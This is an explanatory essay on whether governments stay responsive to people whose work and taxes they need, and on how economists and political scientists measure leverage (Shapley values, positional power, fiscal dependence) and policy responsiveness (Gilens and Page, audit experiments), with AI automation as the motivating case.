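# Do institutions serve people in proportion to how much they need them? The evidence and how to measure it

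## The claim that states serve the people they need

States provide ordinary people with schools, courts, pensions and, in many countries, some say in who governs. One long-standing explanation is that rulers need ordinary people. Governments are funded largely by taxes on wages and household spending, armies recruit from the population, and factory owners need workers to earn anything. A government that lets its people go hungry or illiterate reduces its own revenue and weakens its defence, and people with a grievance can refuse to work, pay taxes or fight until someone addresses it.

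Several writers have applied this explanation to artificial intelligence (AI). If machines come to do most of the work, and tax revenue comes mainly from the companies that own the machines, rulers will need ordinary people less. These writers infer that rulers will then do less for ordinary people. Their inference depends on a historical link between how much rulers need people and how much they do for them, and scholars had debated that link for decades before anyone applied it to AI.

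*Institutional responsiveness* is the degree to which the actions of a government or other institution vary with what a group of people wants or needs. A government that opens clinics where people are ill is responsive even if nobody voted on the clinics. *Economic leverage* is the loss a group can impose on those in power by withdrawing what it supplies, such as work, taxes or military service. *Indispensability* is how hard it is to replace what the group supplies. Enslaved workers on a sugar plantation were indispensable to the planter but had very little leverage, because they faced violence if they refused to work. An indispensable group has leverage only if it can withhold what it supplies, a condition that popular versions of the argument often omit.

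The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, meaning land, buildings, machines and software. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a survey of ways to share the gains from automation, explains why a fall in the labour share raises inequality unless a government steps in. Each person has only one brain, so the capacity to work is spread fairly widely, but a small number of people own most capital and fewer still own AI services.

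### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument runs:

1. Rulers respond to the people whose contribution they need.
2. Ordinary people won schools, votes and welfare largely because rulers needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
3. AI could supply those contributions more cheaply.
4. Nothing else would hold responsiveness up.

If all four are true, institutions will stop looking after most people as AI takes over their roles.

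Premise 1 can hold even if rulers are kind. A kind finance minister still has to find the money for schools, and finds it more easily when schooling produces taxpayers. Premise 2 is a causal claim about the past, and the word "largely" is important because the disappearance of need would matter much less if need was only one cause among five. Premise 3 concerns technology and prices. Its strongest form assumes what *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* calls transformative AI, systems that let unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. A weaker form would be enough for the argument, since rulers could lose much of their need for people well before that point.

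Premise 4 gets the least attention, though it probably deserves the most. Someone can accept that states built welfare systems because they needed people, and that AI will remove that need, but still reject the conclusion because they think elections, courts or habit would preserve the welfare state. Without premise 4, the argument shows only that the welfare state will lose one of the things that sustain it.

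### How the argument developed

The American sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known version of the historical half of this claim in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), a book about how war and the need to fund it shaped European governments. *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere* (1995) summarizes Tilly's causal argument. After about 1750, European armies and navies grew enormously. Rulers turned from mercenaries to their own populations for troops, and imposed new taxes to pay them. People resisted through evasion or open revolt. Rulers responded with force, persuasion and bargaining, and in doing so built an administration that reached every locality. Citizenship emerged from this struggle. Tilly treats it as a continuing series of dealings in which the person and the state each hold enforceable rights against the other.

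France is the clearest case. An earlier revolutionary rule had reserved the *franchise* (the right to vote, and also the set of people who have it) for men of some means. In the autumn of 1792 a new constitution dropped the distinction, largely on the ground that men liable for military service should help elect the government they might die for. Wage-earners without property could now vote, but servants still could not, and women could not until the 1940s. The bargain of votes for military service did not ensure obedience, and in March 1793 a call for a large levy of troops set off resistance across the west and south of the country. Tilly also warns against equating citizenship with democracy, since Mussolini and Franco both emphasized the bonds of citizenship, and doubts that countries that have built either will necessarily keep it.

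Tilly lists extensive taxation at home, as opposed to revenue drawn directly from exports, among the conditions for binding consultation, in which a government must consult its citizens about policies and officials and abide by the result. States that live on such export revenue are the natural test of his argument. The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi had already described some of them, the oil monarchies of the Gulf, in *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987), a chapter from a volume he edited with Giacomo Luciani. In the broad sense, a *rentier state* lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and not on taxing its people's work. Beblawi's definition is narrower. It requires that rent predominate in the economy and come from abroad, that only a few people take part in producing it, and that the government be its main recipient. The Arab oil states of the 1980s fitted this definition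 closely, since oil brought in more than 90% of government revenue while employing no more than 2 to 3% of the labour force.

Beblawi thus added a case in which the state does not need ordinary people's taxes. With almost no taxes to pay, citizens were "far less demanding in terms of political participation". Yet the same governments provided education, health care and social security free or very cheaply, at a standard that Beblawi calls usually adequate and sometimes excellent. These services came from the ruler's benevolence, as did gifts of land and government contracts. A population can therefore have good health care but little political say, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other, though later writers on AI have not always distinguished between the two.

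*Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), an essay by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, connects this history to automation. Democracy was very rare for about five thousand years of recorded states and has been common for about two hundred, which is a short record from which to predict that it will last. To explain its recent spread, Garfinkel borrows a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites compare what they would lose by granting democracy with what they would lose by refusing it. Industrialization meant they had less to lose by granting it, because a car factory is harder to seize and divide than a landed estate and because factory owners gain from an educated workforce. It also made refusal riskier, because crowds gathered in cities, governments relied on mass armies, and unrest could stop long supply chains.

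Full automation would reverse both changes. Strikes and draft resistance would no longer hurt elites, and automated policing might contain revolts. Elites would also have more to fear from elections, because a large population living on welfare payments would have strong reasons to vote for heavy redistribution. In the simple form of the argument, rulers only lose a reason to be generous. Garfinkel adds that they would gain a reason to take the vote away. Garfinkel would bet against democracy in the long run, but concedes that such theories are very hard to confirm and that many historical cases do not fit.

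In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument about the state to the economy and culture in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their main contribution bears on premise 4. Companies that profit from replacing people would spend part of those profits on influencing the state and public opinion. This would make it harder to use the state to protect people's place in the economy, for example by taxing automation or reserving jobs, and would lead to more replacement and more profit. Competition would then remove companies that held back from replacing people. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or anyone intending the result.

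Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine gave the argument a memorable name in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. The name plays on the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and govern worse than their neighbours. Drago and Laine hold that powerful actors care about ordinary people both because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten those actors' hold on power. They apply this to companies as well as states, citing the lavish perks of Silicon Valley engineers as an example of what scarce workers can extract. They also argue that even if parents always want human teachers, a state that no longer earns anything from educated workers has no incentive to fund the school.

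People other than researchers have since made the argument too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that democracy is ultimately protected by the economy's inability to run without the mass of the people, and that its implicit social contract may fail if they lose this leverage. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the AI systems in question. The essay refers to others for the argument and instead offers figures on wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US national output, which would be about $600 billion today, and Elon Musk already has roughly $700 billion. These figures show that wealth is becoming concentrated at the top, but not that governments have begun to ignore everyone else.

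*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI tokens (the small units of text that a language model reads and writes), goes further and treats the link between needing people and serving them as established. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that live on oil and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, and Beblawi had described the free public services of the Arab oil states almost forty years earlier. The case for a token tax may survive the error, but the error shows how easily the claim that rulers don't need their citizens' taxes can turn into the claim that rulers let their citizens starve. The evidence from oil states is much more mixed.

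### Three versions of the link

Most of these works leave open how responsiveness would move as leverage fell, and there are at least three possibilities.

In the *proportional version*, responsiveness rises and falls in proportion to leverage. In the *threshold version*, responsiveness holds until leverage drops below some level, then collapses. In the *persistence version*, people needed leverage to win their rights but do not need it to keep them, so responsiveness depends on a group's peak leverage and a later fall has little effect.

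Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government's *fiscal dependence* (the share of its revenue that comes from taxing the work and spending of ordinary residents) is 80% today, 50% in fifteen years and 10% in thirty. If the proportional version is right, policy will follow popular wants noticeably less by year fifteen, which will give voters some warning while they still have much of their leverage. If the threshold version is right, little will have changed by then, and people will lose services and rights quickly at some point in the next fifteen years. If persistence is right, services and rights will be much the same in year thirty as they are today, unless something other than lost leverage has damaged them.

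The threshold and persistence versions predict the same thing at year fifteen, though they justify very different amounts of worry. A country where leverage has fallen halfway and nothing has gone wrong is equally good evidence for both. Only cases in which a group lost nearly all its leverage can distinguish them, and few clean historical cases exist.

*The Intelligence Curse* leans towards a slow form of the proportional version. Drago and Laine grant that governments and cultures have a lot of inertia, but they expect incentives to outweigh it in the long run. They also allow for persistence in Norway, which they count as a rentier state. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it has spent the proceeds on its people. They regard it as an exception that few countries could copy. A defender of persistence would answer that the rich democracies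 now adopting AI resemble Norway before oil far more than they resemble the Gulf in 1950.

### Rival explanations

Premise 4 fails if something other than need keeps institutions responsive, and there are three main candidates. Rulers may give way because they fear revolt, which people can join whether or not they have jobs. Politicians may serve people because they compete for votes, and a pensioner's or unemployed person's vote counts the same as a worker's. Or rulers and citizens may act on ideas and norms about what a government owes its people, even when they gain nothing by it.

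These explanations overlap with leverage. A general strike, for example, both withdraws labour and threatens order. Elections explain why governments court people who can vote, but not why states gave those people the vote in the first place, which Tilly attributes to the states' need for them.

The influence of norms can also depend on how much the state needs its citizens. *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (Muñoz-Sobrado, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which citizens ask themselves what would happen if everyone behaved as they do. These citizens pay their taxes even where enforcement is weak, because they consider evasion wrong. Under some conditions, their morality leads the elite to provide public goods that it would otherwise have withheld. The model offers an alternative to the view that rulers respond only to threats. But the citizens' morality affects the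 elite through their willingness to pay taxes, and a government that drew its revenue from a handful of AI companies would need that willingness much less.

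## Measuring how much a group of people is needed

Testing whether rulers respond to the people they need requires first measuring how much they need them. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the American sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) defined power in a way that applies to governments as well as to couples and playmates. He thought it empty to call someone powerful without saying over whom, since a person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another. He therefore treated power as a property of a relation, in which A's power over B equals B's dependence on A.

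B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A provides, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, allowing for what B would have to give up to do so. Emerson illustrates this with two children who have only each other to play with, so neither has more power. A third child then moves into the neighbourhood and befriends the first but not the second. The second child is as good a playmate as before, but the first now has an alternative, and Emerson predicts that the first will slowly come to dominate. Workers can lose power in the same way when an employer buys a machine that does part of their job, even if they work as well as ever.

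Dependence is also mutual, and Emerson calls the difference between the two sides' power over each other the *power advantage*. A government may need its citizens' taxes as much as it did a generation ago and still gain an advantage over them, because more of them now rely on it for their income. Most measures of leverage cover only one side's dependence.

People often judge need by importance. Emerson asks whether a baseball team values its pitcher above its centre fielder because pitching matters more or because good pitchers are harder to find. Emerson suspects scarcity has done more to shape such rankings.

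### Output, replacement and refusal

A group's output, the difficulty of replacing the group and its ability to refuse work are separate quantities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the crane drivers at a port have an output worth 100 a month to its owner. If they left, the owner could hire retired drivers and still make 85. The drivers' indispensability is therefore 15, the amount the owner would lose after finding the best available replacement. Their leverage is also 15 if they are free to strike, but close to zero if the police would force them back to work. This is why landlords short of labour have sometimes chosen force over better pay.

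The owner's loss also depends on how long the refusal lasts. If the retired drivers need a week to arrive, a surprise strike costs the owner everything for that week and much less afterwards.

People usually need to organize to refuse effectively, because an owner loses very little when one driver stays at home. In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2000) distinguishes *structural power*, which workers have from their place in the economy, from *associational power*, which they gain by forming unions, parties and similar bodies. Emerson had already listed such coalitions among four ways to correct an unequal relation. In the other three, the weaker party wants less, finds alternatives, or gives the stronger party something new to value, such as status.

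### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value* is a standard measure in economics of how much each party contributes when output depends on several of them. It is the average amount of output a party adds when it joins the others, taken over every possible order in which the parties could join one at a time. If v(S) is what a group S can produce by itself, the Shapley value of party i is the average of v(S with i) − v(S) over all these orders, where S is the group that joined before i.

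The mathematician Lloyd Shapley applied the idea to a landlord and landless peasants in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967). The same method works for a factory owner and two workers. Suppose the owner produces 0 alone, 60 with one worker and 100 with two, and the workers produce nothing without the owner. The owner is equally likely to arrive first, adding 0, second, adding 60, or third, adding 100. The owner's value is the average of these amounts, (0 + 60 + 100) / 3, or 53.3. The two workers split the remaining 46.7 equally, getting 23.3 each.

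Now the owner buys a machine that can do part of the work.

| | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the owner alone | 0 | 50 |
| Output with one worker | 60 | 80 |
| Output with two workers | 100 | 100 |
| Owner's Shapley value | 53.3 | 76.7 |
| Each worker's Shapley value | 23.3 | 11.7 |

Output with both workers is still 100, and the owner can still gain by employing both, since output would drop by 20 if either left. Job and production figures would therefore show no change. But each worker's value has halved, because the owner can now produce much more without them. If both workers walked out, output would once have fallen to zero, but now it would fall only to 50.

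The result holds without Shapley's formula. Under pure competition, which Shapley uses as a contrast, each worker earns what the last worker hired adds, and that wage also halves, from 40 to 20. A union does little to prevent the loss, since two workers who bargain as one each get 25 before the machine and 12.5 after it. An unemployed third worker would do as much damage as the machine. If the owner has no machine and no job for the third worker, each worker's value is again 11.7.

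Workers can therefore lose leverage without the loss showing up in employment figures. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a mathematical model of why firms automate too much, includes an extreme case in which wages fall until the workers who keep their jobs are paid little more than the cost of the machines that could replace them.

Some evidence suggests that the mere possibility of replacement lowers pay. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, combined a large US household survey with an index of how easily a machine could do each job. The threat of automation reduced wages even where no employer had adopted the technology, and more so where unions were stronger. However, automatable jobs may also pay less for reasons the index does not capture. Leduc and Liu (2019), in *Are Workers Losing to Robots?*, note that the US labour share stayed at historically low levels despite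 years of strong employment growth, which they attribute partly to workers' weaker position in wage negotiations. Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power*, base the bargaining argument on a business cycle model, so it depends on the model's assumptions as well as the data.

Wages need not equal Shapley values. Economists expect them to be equal when no contract can compel workers to stay and their skills are hard to replace (Gans 2025, *Endogenous Firm Ownership in General Equilibrium*). Shapley's simple calculation also assumes that people lose little by carrying out their threats. But strikers lose their wages, and tax rebels may go to prison, so leverage over a government depends partly on how people would fare if they followed through.

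### Leverage over a ruler

In *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, the political theorist David Wiens (2013) models this with a ruler, a small elite and the mass of citizens. The ruler controls a benefit worth 1 and can keep it, spend it on private favours for the elite, or spend it on public goods for the citizens, such as schools and courts. The elite and the citizens can then accept the decision, use some of their resources to lobby against it, or withdraw their support. Wiens calls withdrawing support "exit", which includes moving assets out of reach, emigrating, rebelling and voting for a rival.

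L is what a group's loyalty is worth to the ruler, on a scale where the benefit the ruler could give the group is worth 1. X is what the group would get from exit, on a scale where staying loyal to a ruler who neglects it is worth 0. The ruler has reason to serve the group only if L is greater than 1 and X is greater than 0, because the group's threat to leave is credible only when X is above 0. A ruler can ignore a senior officer who keeps the ruler in power but expects any successor to remove or kill him, because he has a high L but no exit. A hugely popular incumbent can also ignore a voter who prefers the challenger, because that voter's L is low.

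Whether a ruler serves citizens also depends on how much the ruler needs the elite. If both groups have valuable loyalty and credible exits, the ruler serves the one whose loyalty is worth more. Citizens can therefore lose public services because the elite's loyalty has become more valuable, even if the ruler needs the citizens as much as before. Measuring only the citizens' leverage would not detect this.

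Because the ruler cannot divide the benefit, the model fits the threshold version of the link between leverage and responsiveness. If there is no rival elite, a fall in the citizens' L from 3 to 1.1 changes nothing, but a further fall to 0.9 removes the ruler's reason to serve them. This result follows from how Wiens set up the game and is not evidence that real governments work this way.

Wiens uses the model to explain why oil harms some countries more than others. Borrowing a phrase from the political scientist Mick Moore, Wiens says a state "earns" its revenue to the extent that it must put effort into working with citizens to get it. Oil revenue takes little such effort, so it lowers the value of citizens' loyalty. Where citizens had no influence over policy before the oil, the ruler has no reason to grant them any. Where they already had secure influence, as in a well-established electoral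 democracy, their votes keep both L and X high even when the ruler no longer needs their taxes. This would give the persistence version a mechanism, provided the ruler cannot use the new money to undermine elections. Wiens does not systematically test the prediction.

### What the usual measures miss

No official statistic combines output, replaceability and the ability to refuse, so researchers use measures that capture only some of these. Emerson held that a concept as general as dependence has no single correct measure.

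The labour share can reveal changes that a count of jobs would miss. In the machine example, it falls from 47% to 23% if pay follows Shapley values, while employment does not change. But the labour share can also fall while workers grow richer. If output doubles from 100 to 200 and total wages rise by half, from 60 to 90, the labour share drops from 60% to 45%. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a model in which AI has both effects, and *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average wages while lowering the labour share.

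The labour share also depends heavily on how it is defined. *Input specificity and labor's bargaining power* (Samartzidis, Mundt and Schulz, 2024) excludes the income of the self-employed and finds an average labour share of 49% across European regions, compared with a conventional figure of about two-thirds. Under any definition, the labour share concerns workers' leverage over employers, which may differ considerably from citizens' leverage over rulers.

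Some economists instead estimate the *wage markdown*, which is what a worker adds to revenue divided by what the worker earns, as Byambasuren does for German manufacturing. A high ratio indicates a strong employer. But automation can reduce how much workers are needed without changing the ratio. In the competitive version of the machine example, each worker's contribution and wage both fall from 40 to 20, so the ratio stays at 1.

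Fiscal dependence comes closer to measuring what a ruler needs, but it still measures only what people contribute and leaves out whether they can refuse. In many countries employers deduct income tax before employees are paid, so employees have little chance to withhold it. Fiscal dependence can also change when nothing has changed for taxpayers, as when a fall in the oil price reduces the rest of an oil state's revenue. And if a government pays people an income and collects sales tax when they spend it, the tax raises measured fiscal dependence, even though the government would have more money if it did neither.

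The *military participation ratio* is the share of the population that serves in the armed forces. A high ratio suggests that a ruler needs many people to fight, but it counts volunteers the same as conscripts who face execution if they desert. It also counts a general the same as a private, though a few hundred officers can sometimes bring down a government. The ratio is usually low in peacetime, even for a government whose defence depends on being able to call up millions.

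The most common proxy for *strike capacity*, the damage that workers could do by stopping work, is union density, the share of employees who belong to a union. *Working-class structural power, associational power, and income inequality* (2025) notes how often researchers use it to measure workers' power in general. Density measures how organized workers are but not how disruptive their position in the economy lets them be, so a thousand unionized dockers count the same as a thousand unionized museum guides. The sociologist Adaner Usmani tries to correct this with a measure of disruptive capacity that takes into account the industries in which people work.

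Strike counts are an unreliable measure of how much workers are needed, partly because the records are incomplete. The Economic Policy Institute's *A growing number of workers went on strike in 2025* (2026) calls the official US count of major stoppages a likely undercount. Even a complete record would mislead, because workers with overwhelming leverage seldom need to strike. Samartzidis and colleagues cite a German metaphor that describes the strike as a sword on the wall, which negotiators may only have to point at. *Strikes and Wages* found no systematic relation between strikes and wages in a large sample of collective bargaining agreements.

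### Positional power

The Italian sociologist Luca Perrone tried to measure *positional power*, the disruption that a group of workers can cause because of where their industry sits in the economy. He estimated it from input-output tables, which show how much each industry buys from every other. For example, a researcher can find the industries that buy electricity, then the industries that buy from those, and so estimate how much of the economy would stop if power workers stopped working. Perrone died in 1980, and Wright edited the work for publication as *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (1983) and a second article in 1984.

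Perrone's results surprised him, according to the labour writer Kim Moody in *In Search of Worker Strategy* (2023). Positional power had some effect on wages in Italy but little on how often workers went on strike. Moody suggests that the threat of a strike may have been enough to win higher pay. The results could also mean that position matters less than Perrone thought.

An industry's size is a poor guide to its position in the supply network. Bahal and Lenzo (2023) compared the usual sales-based measure of an industry's weight with an estimate of how far a shock to it would spread through its customers and suppliers. The sales-based measure understated industries' importance, and some industries' importance changed substantially over time while their sales-based weight stayed stable.

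Input-output tables show who buys from whom, but not what buyers would do if a supplier stopped. Samartzidis and colleagues try to infer this from the shape of supply networks in 248 regions of 24 European countries between 2000 and 2010. They reason that an input used by many industries is probably standard and easy to replace, while one that passes along a narrow chain is probably specialized. Workers received a larger share of income where they made specialized inputs, even after the researchers accounted for unionization and unemployment. Specialization explains differences between places better than changes over time.

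Their assumption is open to question, because nearly every industry uses electricity and few could quickly find a substitute. *Globalization and Income Distribution* starts from nearly the opposite idea, that workers gain power when their industry is central to the world's supply network, and finds higher labour shares in central industries across 40 countries. Both may be right about some industries, but until someone measures replacement directly, we can't tell from a correlation with the labour share which of them has measured leverage.

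Those in power can also respond to workers' strong position by taking away their ability to refuse work. Moody cites Katy Fox-Hodess, who studies dockworkers in Latin America and finds that states are more likely to intervene in more strategic industries. In 2002 President George W. Bush used a federal labour law to halt action by dockworkers on the US west coast, and the Biden administration later stepped in to stop a national rail strike. In both cases the government made it much harder for workers to use their position in the economy, even though that position had not changed.

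Perrone's method also handles automation poorly, because it measures how much the economy needs an industry, on the assumption that the industry needs its workers. A power grid that ran without staff would keep its place in the tables. Moody reports that the researcher Nantina Vgontzas argued that AI-directed work had largely removed the positional power of Amazon's warehouse workers. Moody replied that people still loaded, picked and drove at the points where one automated system met the next.

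*Structural Leverage at Work*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, applies the measure to occupations instead of industries by combining US input-output tables with data on who works where. This brings the measure closer to people, but it treats an occupation's position in the economy separately from how easily employers could replace its workers. An occupation could therefore keep a high score after a machine could do its work, as long as employers kept hiring people to do it.

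## Measuring how far institutions respond to citizens

Besides measuring people's leverage, a researcher has to measure what they get in return for it. This could mean measuring whether policy matches what people want, whether it changes because they want something, or whether they end up healthy, schooled and safe. A government can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Agreement with public opinion, which political scientists call *congruence*, is the easiest measure to calculate. Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 votes cast by legislators in ten US states on 33 laws with majority opinion in each legislator's district. A match does not show that opinion influenced the vote, because a legislator who ignores voters will still often agree with them if they happen to think alike.

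In 2015 two political scientists disagreed about this distinction. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argued that US policy ends up about where it would if policymakers followed the middle class and ignored the affluent, even on issues where the two groups' support differs. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, agreed that middle-income Americans often get what they want but replied that this is different from having influence. People who get the policies they want only because they agree with whoever decides have no protection once that agreement ends.

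Following a country over time helps to show whether governments follow public opinion or shape it, because a cause has to come before its effect. Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien did this for public spending in the United States, Britain and Canada in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010). Governments tended to spend more after the public asked for more, and public support for further increases then fell, much as a thermostat turns off the heating once a room is warm. If governments had merely been persuading people to support their plans, support should have risen after spending did. A recession or a war could still have changed both public opinion and spending.

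Researchers can measure welfare outcomes such as child mortality without polls, so they can use them to study dictatorships and periods before polling existed. These outcomes also suit the part of the leverage argument about needs, since a ruler may keep workers healthy without asking what they want. But governments only partly control these outcomes. Wlezien notes in *On Policy Responsiveness* (2026) that what governments produce can differ substantially from the results people experience. A falling death rate can also come from a ruler's generosity, as it may have in Oman, which cut child mortality far more than Equatorial Guinea did although both had oil.

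### The opinion-policy method

The best-known attempt to measure influence is Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 on whether Americans favoured a specific change in federal policy. For each question they estimated support at the 50th income percentile, to represent average citizens, and at the 90th, to represent economic elites. They also recorded which groups on a list of powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

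The table gives their coefficients. A larger number means that adoption depended more on that group's position.

| | Tested alone | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that, with other groups held neutral, a policy's chance of adoption rose from about 18% to 45% when support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five. The same increase among average citizens left the chance at about 30%. They concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence".

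Some arithmetic shows how 0.64 can shrink to 0.03. Call the correlation between the two income groups' opinions r. If their opinions vary by about the same amount, and interest groups are left aside, the average citizen's coefficient in the joint test is roughly

(0.64 − 0.81r) / (1 − r²)

Gilens and Page estimate a correlation of 0.78 between the preferences of average citizens and those of the affluent, after correcting for survey error. With that value, the estimated influence of average citizens is 0.02 when affluent preferences are held constant. Average citizens with no influence would have scored about 0.63 when tested alone (0.78 × the affluent's 0.81), because they so often agree with the affluent. They scored 0.64, so almost none of their score can be attributed to their own influence.

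Gilens and Page acknowledged limits to their findings. The preferences of all three groups together explain only 7.4% of the variation in outcomes. Their "affluent" household earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, a comfortable income but far below an oligarch's. Change is also difficult in the American system regardless of who wants it, and even proposals with the support of 80% of the public passed only about 43% of the time.

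The study does not measure leverage. Affluent people pay more tax, but they also vote and donate more, so their greater influence, if real, could have several explanations besides the government's need for them.

### Can anyone separate groups that agree so often?

The result is very sensitive to r. Before the correction for survey error, r was 0.94. If the other figures stayed the same, an r of 0.70 would give average citizens a coefficient of about 0.14, and an r of 0.85 would give them −0.17, as if officials deliberately acted against them. Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that the correction is almost certainly too large and that the data cannot support firm conclusions either way.

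Bashir (2015) had challenged the same result with simulated data, but this evidence is weaker than it seems. When average citizens' true coefficient was about 0.4, the method estimated it as near zero in more than a fifth of trials. However, the simulation kept only about 5% of the datasets it generated, those in which each group's coefficient when tested alone was close to the one in the real data. As the formula shows, those separate coefficients and r nearly determine the joint result, so the filter favoured near-zero estimates. Without the filter, and without converting the outcome to a yes or no, fewer than 1% of trials gave an estimate near zero.

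A simpler approach is to count how often each income group gets its way when they disagree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on 89.6% of the proposals. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%, a split that Bashir had also reported.

This near tie overstates the middle's influence, because most proposals fail and the middle opposed change more often than the affluent did. If the government had ignored both groups and passed a third of the 185 proposals at random, the middle would have won about 97 of them, rather than the 87 it did win. The adoption rates are more informative. The government adopted 37% of the changes that only the affluent favoured and 26% of those that only the middle favoured, so the affluent had a real advantage but were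 far from dominant.

Enns mainly criticizes a method that Gilens used in earlier work to get around the overlap. Gilens kept only the proposals on which rich and poor differed by more than ten percentage points and looked at whose support predicted adoption. The poor's support appeared to make no difference. Four proposals with invented numbers show how this method can mislead.

| Proposal | Poor in favour | Rich in favour | Chance of adoption |
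|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 36% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 44% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| D | 80% | 60% | 28% |

The rich support A and B more than the poor do, and the poor support C and D more than the rich do. From A to B, and from C to D, support rises by 40 points in both groups and the chance of adoption rises by 8 points. But a line fitted through all four is flat when the chance of adoption is plotted against the poor's support, and rises by about 13 points for every 40 when it is plotted against the rich's. The trend with the poor's support holds within each pair but disappears when the pairs are combined, which statisticians call *Simpson's paradox*.

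In simulations where rich and poor had equal influence, Enns found that the method put the poor's influence near zero and tripled that of the rich. The method also implies that federal officials disregarded Democrats and independents for over two decades and acted against women's wishes, which is hard to believe.

Even with the corrected method, the results do not prove that the poor have influence. When Enns simulated a government that responded only to the rich, the method still showed the poor having influence, because rich and poor people's opinions overlapped so much. Treating the public as one group avoids this problem. In that analysis, public support predicted policy adoption about as strongly as interest groups' positions did.

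Proposals A and C are still a problem for Enns's argument. Each has 40% support in one group and 20% in the other, but the one the rich prefer passes almost twice as often, and the real data show a similar pattern. In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires ..."?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked whether the popular conclusion therefore still holds. Enns answered that the pattern includes proposals that few affluent people supported. Only 17% of them wanted a 1986 cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, but under this pattern the cut had a better chance of passing because even fewer of the poor wanted it. It is hard to see this as the affluent getting their way, and business lobbies or politicians' own views may explain it. Gelman is right that the poor do worse under such a system whatever the cause, but the pattern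 does not show that officials ignore them.

### Evidence from other countries

In *Not Just Money* (2021), Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer applied a similar test to about 750 German policy proposals from 1980 to 2013. Decisions followed the opinions of better-off groups much more closely than those of workers. German parties depend far less on private donors than American ones do, so donations are unlikely to be the whole explanation. As in the American research, it is hard to tell which group's opinions decisions follow when those opinions overlap heavily.

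In *Affluence and Congruence* (2022), Noam Lupu and Zach Warner compared the views of citizens and legislators in about fifty countries and found that legislators' views were generally closer to those of the affluent. That agreement could arise simply because most legislators are affluent themselves, even if they do not respond to affluent citizens. In *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024), Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell compared policies with public opinion across many countries and found that policies slightly favoured the preferences of the rich. Together, these studies make it likely that institutions favour the better-off to some degree, but they do not show that ordinary people have no influence.

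### Audit experiments

In an *audit experiment*, researchers send officials requests that are identical except for one detail, which they assign at random. Any consistent difference in the replies must come from that detail, so overlapping opinions are no longer a problem.

In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu posed as citizens in hardship and asked 2,103 Chinese county governments, through their websites, for help with welfare payments. Some requests added that people in the same position might take collective action, some that the writer would complain to higher officials, and some that the writer was a loyal, long-standing member of the Communist Party. About a third of counties answered the plain request. Adding either threat raised that share by roughly eight to ten percentage points, while claiming party loyalty made no clear difference.

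This is good evidence that threats can win a response without competitive elections. But the threat was of disorder, not of withheld work or taxes, so fear of revolt explains the result at least as well as economic leverage does. Complaints to superiors worked almost as well as collective action, which suggests that county officials were partly protecting their careers. A more direct test of economic leverage would vary the writer's economic importance, for example by presenting the same petitioner either as an employee of the county's largest taxpayer or as someone who has long been unemployed.

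Replying also takes little effort. Enns distinguishes this *service responsiveness* from responsiveness in policy. An official may answer every letter even if the government never changes a law.

### Expert indices

Few countries have long runs of polls, so historical comparisons often rely on expert ratings. The largest source is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg. Several specialists on each country answer detailed questions, such as how free the opposition is to organize, and a statistical model adjusts for experts who grade more harshly than others. V-Dem's electoral democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the right to vote, clean elections, elected office-holders, and freedom of expression and association.

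The index measures whether people have the means to make their government respond, but not whether it does. A country with fair elections could score highly even if its parliament neglected the poor, and a monarchy would score badly even if it had excellent clinics. V-Dem also asks how evenly political power is spread across income groups and whether public spending benefits everyone or only favoured groups. Those answers come closer to measuring responsiveness, though they are still judgements.

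Experts' moods may affect their ratings. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng found that countable indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little of the recent global decline in democracy that expert ratings showed. V-Dem researchers dispute that pessimism explains the gap. The electoral index also includes the right to vote, so a study that uses it to show that voting rights improve responsiveness is partly circular.

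### What a fair test would look like

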